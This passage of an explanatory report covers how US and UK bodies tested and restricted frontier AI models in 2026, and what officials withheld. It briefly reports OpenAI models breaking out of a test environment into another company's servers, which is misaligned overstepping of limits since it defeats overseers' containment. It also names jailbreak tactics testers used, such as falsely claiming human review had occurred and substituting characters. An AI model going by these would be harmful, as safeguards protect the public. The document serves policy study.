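# Secrecy and disclosure in government oversight of frontier AI releases

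## How governments review frontier AI models, and what can be kept secret

Public bodies review frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, by testing them, usually before the public can use them, and sometimes decide who may have them. In 2026 these models included Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which can write software, look for security flaws in it and work through long tasks with little human direction. The testing began as a voluntary arrangement between companies and small government institutes. During 2026 the United States went further. It issued an order that took two models offline, helped limit the release of others, and wrote a review procedure that it has not published. The White House, members of Congress from both parties and a range of campaign groups now disagree about how much of this officials may reasonably keep secret.

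### What it means to release a model

A release decision determines whether, when and to whom a model is made available, and either a company or a government can make it. A model starts in internal use, when only the developer's staff and computers run it. Under limited access, the developer lets in a chosen set of outside organisations. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the project's members received the model to repair weaknesses in their own systems. US officials call organisations cleared for this kind of early use "trusted partners". Under general access, anyone who signs up can use the model, but the developer still controls the service and can switch it off.

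A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, alter it and remove its safeguards. Z.ai, a Chinese company, published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, and no government order could have recalled them. Anthropic could disable its two suspended models for every user worldwide that same month because it had never published their weights.

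Governments want to see models first mainly because of computer security. A model that finds software flaws quickly can help both attackers and defenders, and early access gives defenders time to patch those flaws. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), follows this reasoning. Under the order, developers may volunteer a model to the government for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. Officials also test whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology explained in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers often hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so evaluators can measure what a model can do with fewer restrictions.

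Governments have interests besides safety because they also use these models. Chatham House noted reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A review tied to the release date also doesn't catch every danger, because models can cause harm during internal use. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models broke out of their testing environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

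### The bodies and their powers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models. It works through voluntary agreements and cannot demand access to a model or block its release. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated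 Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

That counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a body within the British government's technology department. It too depends on agreement, because no statute gives it a right to see a model before release. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has binding legal powers under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and impose fines, but developers do not need its approval before releasing a model.

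The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that coordinates national cyber policy, has a leading part in the US review of frontier models but no licensing power. After consulting ONCD and other offices, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those that cross a classified threshold of cyber capability. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, contrasts this classified threshold with the EU's public criteria for placing a model in a risk tier.

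The US body with compulsory power is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. These controls can apply to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as to shipments abroad, and BIS used them in June 2026 to restrict the two Anthropic models. Under section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, nothing in the part on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, but section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority, including BIS's export control power. A developer can therefore face both a voluntary review and a binding export order over the same model.

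### Five things to hide, and five audiences

Officials who review a frontier AI model can keep any of five things secret. The rules are the procedure and standards that apply to every model. The individual decision is what officials decided about one model or company, and the evidence is the test results and intelligence they based it on. The access list names the organisations that may use a restricted model. The legal authority is the statute or constitutional power under which officials claim to act. A government could publish all its rules but keep its evidence secret, or announce a decision without naming the law behind it.

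A document can be open to one group and closed to another, as happened with the review framework, the unpublished US document that sets out how the voluntary review works. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the large AI companies had read the framework, while the open-source developers who compete with them were largely left out. Secrecy also makes court review difficult, because judges can review only an action that somebody can identify and challenge. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that is suing to obtain the framework, made this point in its *Complaint* (2026).

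In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators asked for the standards, the names of the responsible agencies and officials, and the legal basis for restrictions on models. They also asked how the administration records the model changes it requests informally when the company knows that refusing could lead to an export control. There may be no public record of such requests.

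On 30 October 2026, ONCD answered Protect Democracy's request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal agency records, subject to nine exemptions. The response is the fullest official account of what the White House is withholding. It included a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index covers 30 records totaling 60 pages, and ONCD released none of them.

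| What officials hide | Audience | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | Other companies | Large AI companies have read the review framework and most open-source developers have not, according to Stan |
| The individual decision | Courts | Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI privately agreed with the government to limit distribution of its newest models |
| The evidence | Independent researchers | CAISI has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported |
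| The access list | The public | ONCD withheld 28 records that identify trusted partners, according to Bot Mutiny |
| The legal authority | Legislators | Five senators had to ask which laws the administration relies on, in the U.S. Senate letter |

The evidence for these examples varies in strength. The withheld partner records appear in the government's own index. Protect Democracy alleges the OpenAI agreement "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. However, the senators also wrote that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration.

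CAISI did not stop publishing altogether after press reports that it had received instructions to stop releasing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded to those reports in his *CAISI Letter* (2026), which asked the White House to let publication continue where possible. The unit's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out after the reports. NIST has also since issued the unit's guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. But neither publication shows how unreleased American models performed.

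### Classified, confidential or only unpublished

A classified record is one that an authorised official has formally marked as secret on national security grounds. Reading it requires a clearance, and leaking it can be a crime. Executive Order 14409 classifies one part of the US review from the start, the benchmarking process that measures a model's cyber capabilities and sets the threshold for a covered frontier model. The order does not describe the voluntary framework as classified. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made the same distinction in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). He said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works.

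Commercially confidential information is information that a company gives the government and expects it to keep private, such as unreleased models, trade secrets and customer lists. Executive Order 14409 provides for nondisclosure and intellectual-property protection when a developer hands over a model. Few developers would volunteer a model without a promise of this kind. Because this secrecy protects the company, the company can usually end it by publishing the material itself, but it is not free to publish a classified document.

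Many government documents are neither classified nor commercially sensitive, and remain unpublished only because officials have chosen not to release them. On 3 August 2026, a White House official took this position on the framework, telling reporters that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone", as quoted by Protect Democracy. A later official could reverse such a choice without declassifying anything or asking a company's permission. FOIA exists largely to give the public access to such records, though Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold internal deliberations and legal advice.

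The same document can move between categories or fall into more than one. By 30 October ONCD was withholding the seven-page framework under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. Exemption 1 protects only properly classified records. Exemption 3 covers material that another statute keeps secret, and ONCD cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share with the government about cyber threats. ONCD added Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, for the partner lists. It said the names came from customer lists it had received in confidence.

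The claim of classification is hard to reconcile with what the official told reporters in August. Both could be true if officials classified all or part of the framework in the meantime, or if the official was speaking imprecisely. Bot Mutiny's account of the index does not show which, if either, happened. FOIA also requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret part, and ONCD answered that the 60 pages contain no such part. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

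### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

- August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- June 2025: The institute becomes CAISI, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety".
- 30 September 2025: CAISI publishes an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.
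- April 2026: Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 9 June 2026: The Wall Street Journal reports that the White House is reining in CAISI.
- 12 June 2026: BIS bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both models for all users.
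- 26 June 2026: Anthropic restores Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners; OpenAI limits access to GPT-5.6.
- 30 June 2026: The Commerce Department lifts its controls on both Anthropic models.
- 14 July 2026: The White House announces GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
- 31 July 2026: Date on the review framework in ONCD's index.
- 3 August 2026: A White House official tells reporters that the framework is complete; five senators ask for the standards and legal authority.
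- 7 August 2026: Protect Democracy files its FOIA requests.
- 1 September 2026: Protect Democracy sues ONCD and three other agencies.
- September 2026: Groups from left and right ask for publication in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).
- Late September 2026: Trump orders agencies to use the term "super intelligence", as reported in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.
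- 12 October 2026: The Information reports a plan to move three CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.
- 30 October 2026: ONCD withholds all 30 records that it found in response to Protect Democracy's request.
- 10 November 2026: Two House members introduce a bill to make pre-release review mandatory, as described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.
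- 3 December 2026: Officials and six companies set dates for carrying out a voluntary safety accord, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.
- 31 December 2026: Date by which those companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety.

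## Confidential testing of unreleased models by governments

Five American developers let CAISI test their models before release, but the public learns little about the results. The agreements behind the tests appear to be unpublished. Since June 2026, outsiders have had to rely mostly on the developers and the British government to learn how American models perform in official tests.

### How a test works

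Testing begins with a voluntary agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their terms, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda.

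The company then supplies the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and separate filters that block its answers. To test the safeguards themselves, evaluators need the version customers will use, with every filter on. A thorough review therefore requires at least two versions of the model, and the developer may still be changing the customer version shortly before release.

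Some of this testing can take place in classified environments, which are facilities and computer systems cleared for secret material. NIST wrote in its May announcement that the agreements support such testing, but didn't say how often it happens. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

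Evaluators use several kinds of tests. In a benchmark, the model attempts a fixed set of problems and evaluators count how many it solves. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. In a cyber range, the model tries to break into a simulated company network. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Evaluators also attack a model's safeguards directly, which engineers call red-teaming.

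After testing, the evaluators tell the company what they found. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes how, in Anthropic's earlier work with CAISI, testers got past a model's safeguards by claiming that human review had already taken place and by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then patched these weaknesses.

The developer may describe a test in its system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model, or the government institute may publish its own report. The announced terms of the US agreements don't guarantee either.

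### Unpublished terms and no stated penalty

NIST announced the agreements in two short press releases, one in 2024 and one in 2026. Neither included the text of any agreement, and none of the texts appears to have been published since. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long CAISI keeps access to a model, whether a company must report later changes to it, or whether the company can veto a public report. (The 30-day access period in Executive Order 14409 applies to the separate White House review.) If companies do have a veto, the White House could lift every restriction on CAISI's publications and the reports on American models might still not appear.

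CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations shows that a small unit has been active, but not what its testing achieved. NIST gave the number without listing the models or saying how many of the tests took place before release, how many found a serious problem, or how many led a company to change anything.

NIST has also not announced any consequence for a bad result. Its May announcement described the agreements as a way to share information, support "voluntary product improvements" and help the government understand what AI can do. A company that learns of a serious flaw can fix it, delay the release or go ahead anyway. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The unit also has no permanent legal standing. Some lawmakers had drafted bills to give it that standing,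 but Congress had passed none of them by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

A finding could still reach an agency that does have compulsory powers, such as BIS. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's technology days before the June export controls took it offline, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. No public rule connects a particular test result to a restriction. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would partly change that. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that the bill would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

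### The halt to CAISI's public reports

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CAISI continued to test models internally. The Journal's story also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

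The Journal's sources also said that White House officials had told CAISI to remove its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had taken it down without explanation. The removal concealed little, because news organisations had covered the agreements the day they were announced and NIST had sent the same text in an e-mail bulletin.

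In the reply the Journal printed, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction and gave no reason for stopping the reports. She said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the administration was "working closely together". She also praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

There are at least two plausible reasons for the halt. Some officials told the Journal's reporters, or told people who spoke to them, that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. The halt may also have been a precaution, since the order classifies the measurement of cyber capabilities and officials may have wanted to settle what was secret before CAISI released anything else. The reported link between the halt and the order's implementation fits this second explanation, but the White House hasn't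 publicly given either one. It also didn't directly answer specific questions the Associated Press asked about the unit in November.

Publication had partly resumed by December 2026. On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On 16 October, CAISI released incident guidance, written with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being instructed to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* called this the first government effort to give developers and users of AI agents information on reducing such risks. On 24 November, CAISI asked for comments, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on draft guidance about measuring uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they already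 know.

CAISI still does not seem to have published any new report devoted to an American model. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why the reports on how safely certain AI systems performed had stopped.

Scale AI, a private company that has a research partnership with CAISI, has filled a small part of the gap. In the autumn it released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, along with its own results for roughly 30 frontier models. The benchmark has 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or ill. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that models answered about half of them accurately, that the best reached about 67%, and that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers can't train on it, which also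 makes the test hard for outsiders to repeat.

The unit may have less freedom to publish in future. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement would put the people who run the tests closer to the officials who reportedly stopped the reports. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others expect the closer link to bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money.

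### What CAISI and UK AISI have disclosed

Several of the evaluations CAISI published before the halt were of Chinese models that were already public. CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber tasks, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, and NIST reported that it was only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model. In 2026 CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and weaker than DeepSeek's technical report suggested.

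Others could challenge that finding because CAISI had published it. CAISI concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared this with an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis, which showed the gap holding fairly steady. The article also suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. Whether or not that's fair, outsiders can't make such comparisons when an evaluation is confidential.

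The Kimi K3 assessment is more detailed. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In ten runs of The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the attack once and reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. NIST gave confidence intervals and the limit on how much text the model could process in each attempt. It also warned that the simulated network had no active defenders.

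Even so, the American models appear mainly for comparison. The written findings refer to the "most cyber-capable" models as a group without naming them, and the evaluators used some private benchmarks that outsiders can't inspect. The assessment also came out a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, so it doesn't show how CAISI handles an unreleased model.

UK AISI publishes results for American models by name. In April 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks and could complete a 32-step network attack. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as similar to Claude Mythos Preview, though slightly worse, at carrying out a cyberattack. The comparison was useful to outsiders because Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organisations, while OpenAI was offering a version of GPT-5.5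 to everyone.

On 1 December, UK AISI released a further report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It describes a new cyber range, Zero Energy, whose builders had not deliberately left a way in. The model had to find its own route through a network that had passed a security design review. UK AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and cautioned that the results don't show how the models behave with the safeguards on.

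Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts at a range that UK AISI had spent five months building. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra solved every run that it finished, though more slowly and at greater cost, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. After the results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take legacy systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and businesses could see the evidence behind this advice.

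UK AISI doesn't publish all its findings at once. In July it released results for two open-weight models and cited figures from similar internal testing in 2025. On Zero Energy, it wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". Engadget took this to mean that the results show only the minimum the models can do, though the wording could sound like a hint about withheld findings. It is easier to prove that a model can do something than to prove that it would fail with more time or better tools.

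The British example suggests that developers will keep submitting models for testing despite some unflattering publicity. UK AISI has no more power than CAISI to demand a model, yet its testers still received OpenAI's later models after it found a serious weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards in April and the finding became public. This is weaker evidence about what developers would tolerate before a release, when bad results could do more commercial damage, or from a government that might respond with export controls. UK AISI also has a much larger budget than CAISI and, by Transformer's count, more than three times the staff, so resources may explain some of the difference in output.

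### What outsiders can check in a system card

When an institute publishes nothing, the system card may be the only public record of its work. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none from CAISI. Transformer suggested that UK AISI was better at finding them. That may be right, but the cards don't rule out other explanations. CAISI might have tested different things, or reported flaws that the companies chose to leave out. Some of its findings might also be classified, so the companies could not have published them.

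A developer also decides how much space to give an outside test in its published report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages. It has about two pages on UK AISI's evaluation of the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers and users intend) and about one on monitorability (how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by watching the model work). Summaries this short can state the main findings, but leave little room for the tasks, failed runs and disagreements that a specialist would want to examine.

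OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, two weeks before UK AISI's report on Zero Energy. In those two weeks, anyone deciding whether to use the model, or how to defend against it, had the developer's account but not the institute's own report.

Outsiders can do some checking themselves by trying to break the safeguards on a public model or running public benchmarks such as ExploitBench on it. But a low score may only mean that the safeguards worked, because the public doesn't get the unrestricted version that government testers use. Models with published weights don't have this problem, so the closed American models, which include the most capable ones, are the hardest to check independently.

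UK AISI has published work on cyber capabilities, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates its case in arguing that safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select. The claim is closer to the truth for safeguards. UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer, UK AISI could not verify the final configuration, so when GPT-5.5 went on general release, the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

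## The release restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government went from testing frontier models to restricting who could use them. It used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models already on sale, and it asked OpenAI to hold back a model that was about to launch. Officials explained little in either case, so most of what outsiders know comes from the companies and from journalists who saw letters or spoke to people involved in the talks.

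### Anthropic's models, 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to Project Glasswing partners.

Within days, several technology executives, including Amazon's Andy Jassy, warned officials that users could jailbreak the models, according to White House allies cited in a news story reposted by techyes. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes tense calls on Friday 12 June between administration officials and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The directive reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an instruction to suspend all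 access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

How long Anthropic had to comply is less certain. Protect Democracy alleges that the directive led to the worldwide suspension within ninety minutes, while its lawyers, Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues (2026), wrote in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* that BIS gave the company ninety minutes to comply. The Washington Post had reported the same figure, according to techyes, but a White House official gave Politico a different account of that day's calls. Anthropic's statement gives the time of the letter but no deadline. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* only that the models went offline "within hours".

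The Commerce Department does not appear to have published the directive. The public learned of it from Anthropic's statement, and a US official then confirmed that the department had sent the letter, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Two weeks of daily talks followed. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a source as saying that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, could discuss in detail with government specialists how the models behave under stress. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

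On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, Annex A, without an export licence. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the first report of the letter. The permission also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Everyone else still had no access to Mythos 5, and Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, without saying what this involved.

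The department lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Alongside the news, Anthropic published commitments to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help the testers, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research.

Some foreign partners had to wait longer. Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 among domestic and foreign Glasswing members. Chatham House noted that the European Union had received an offer of access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days.

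### Competing accounts of the danger

Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. By 30 June it could report that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

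Anthropic argued that this gave attackers nothing new. It reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same exploit code. If that's right, taking Fable 5 offline didn't deprive attackers of much. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, with a lot of money at stake, and its post describes the Amazon report without reproducing it.

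David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a much more serious account. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks and Anthropic may be describing the same code. Exploit code is literally part of a weapon, even if several other models can write it too, so the dispute is partly about whether officials should judge a model on its own or compare it with what attackers can already use.

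Other reports pointed to China. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) said the restrictions followed suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5. Semafor reported that US officials were concerned about partners with close Chinese links, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Concern about Chinese access would explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was open only to selected partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards made little difference to it. It would also fit the mention of "diversion risks" in Lutnick's letter, since diversion in export control means that a product ends up with someone other than its approved recipient. The focus on foreigners is weaker evidence, because export controls target foreign access whatever the underlying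 worry is.

Anthropic says CAISI researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI does not appear to have published that finding or the tests behind it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of the safeguards on a model that another part had forced offline. Officials may have disagreed with each other, acted before they had CAISI's results, or cared more about who was using Mythos 5.

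Lutnick explained the partial reversal by saying that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. But the new classifier protected Fable 5, which remained blocked for another four days. The safeguard for Mythos 5 may have been only the shorter list of users. According to Protect Democracy, neither the names in Annex A nor the criteria for choosing them were public by September. ONCD later withheld records that identify trusted partners.

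Officials had a plausible reason to say little at first, because a public description of an unfixed jailbreak could help others repeat it. That reason became much weaker on 30 June, once Anthropic had blocked the technique and described it publicly. It never applied to the criteria for restoring access.

### An order addressed to one company

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, concluded that the directive was most likely an "is informed" letter, a tool BIS has under the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations set out which goods, software and technical information need an export licence. When BIS changes the rules for everyone, it may have to publish a proposal and invite comments, which takes time. With an "is informed" letter, it tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item, and the requirement takes effect immediately.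 BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter needs no public notice because it changes one company's obligations rather than the general rules. A rival with a similar model may learn nothing about what prompted the letter unless the recipient or an official discloses it.

The regulations also cover "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to France. This is how an export directive could stop Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States from using the company's models.

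The government had not published its legal basis when Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, so he had to infer it. Lutnick's later letter supports his reading, since it refers to export licences and deemed exports. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", meaning that it looked defensible before a detailed examination. No one had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Biden administration had briefly added model weights to the control list, but President Trump rescinded that rule when he returned to office.

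The legal difficulty is deciding what, if anything, Anthropic exports when someone abroad types a question into Claude. The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as technology, but they stay on the company's servers. A control on weights alone would therefore affect Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary customers, and it could shut out researchers needed to fix the problem.

The government could instead argue that the model's answers are the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. Instructions for building an attack might therefore count as technology, but most of what people ask Claude for would not. To justify a ban on all foreign use, officials would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block the dangerous answers, which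 was the point the two sides disputed.

The broadest position is that using the model remotely is an export. Rozenshtein doubted this, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend the controls to such use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The Commerce Department nonetheless seems to have taken the broadest position. Lutnick's letter refers to exporting the "Claude Mythos 5 Model" to the organisations in Annex A. Anthropic responded by restoring their access, and nothing in the reports suggests that it sent them the weights.

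On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a small company that builds litigation software on top of frontier models, sued the government in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case went ahead. The government withdrew the directive a week later. Legion then dropped the case voluntarily, as its chief executive explained in a sworn statement for Protect Democracy's lawsuit (Rothrock 2026, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*). The suit did not settle whether BIS may use export controls this way.

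Rothrock's statement also shows that the order affected people it was not aimed at. He learned of it when Fable 5 stopped working mid-project. His company's other software developers are in Canada, and he pointed out that the directive treated citizens of a close ally the same as citizens of an adversary. Rothrock said he did not oppose careful review of powerful models, and he acknowledged that the withheld records might show fair criteria applied evenly. But he complained that a customer could not tell whether the criteria were fair and evenly applied, or judge how likely another shutdown was.

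Developers can prepare for part of that risk. A briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. With such checks, a developer could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, though Rothrock's Canadian colleagues would still lose access.

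In its 12 June statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, but said the directive fell short of that standard. Rozenshtein similarly argued that Congress would have to supply standards and a defined process if the government wanted to switch frontier models on and off.

### OpenAI's limited release, 25 June to 9 July

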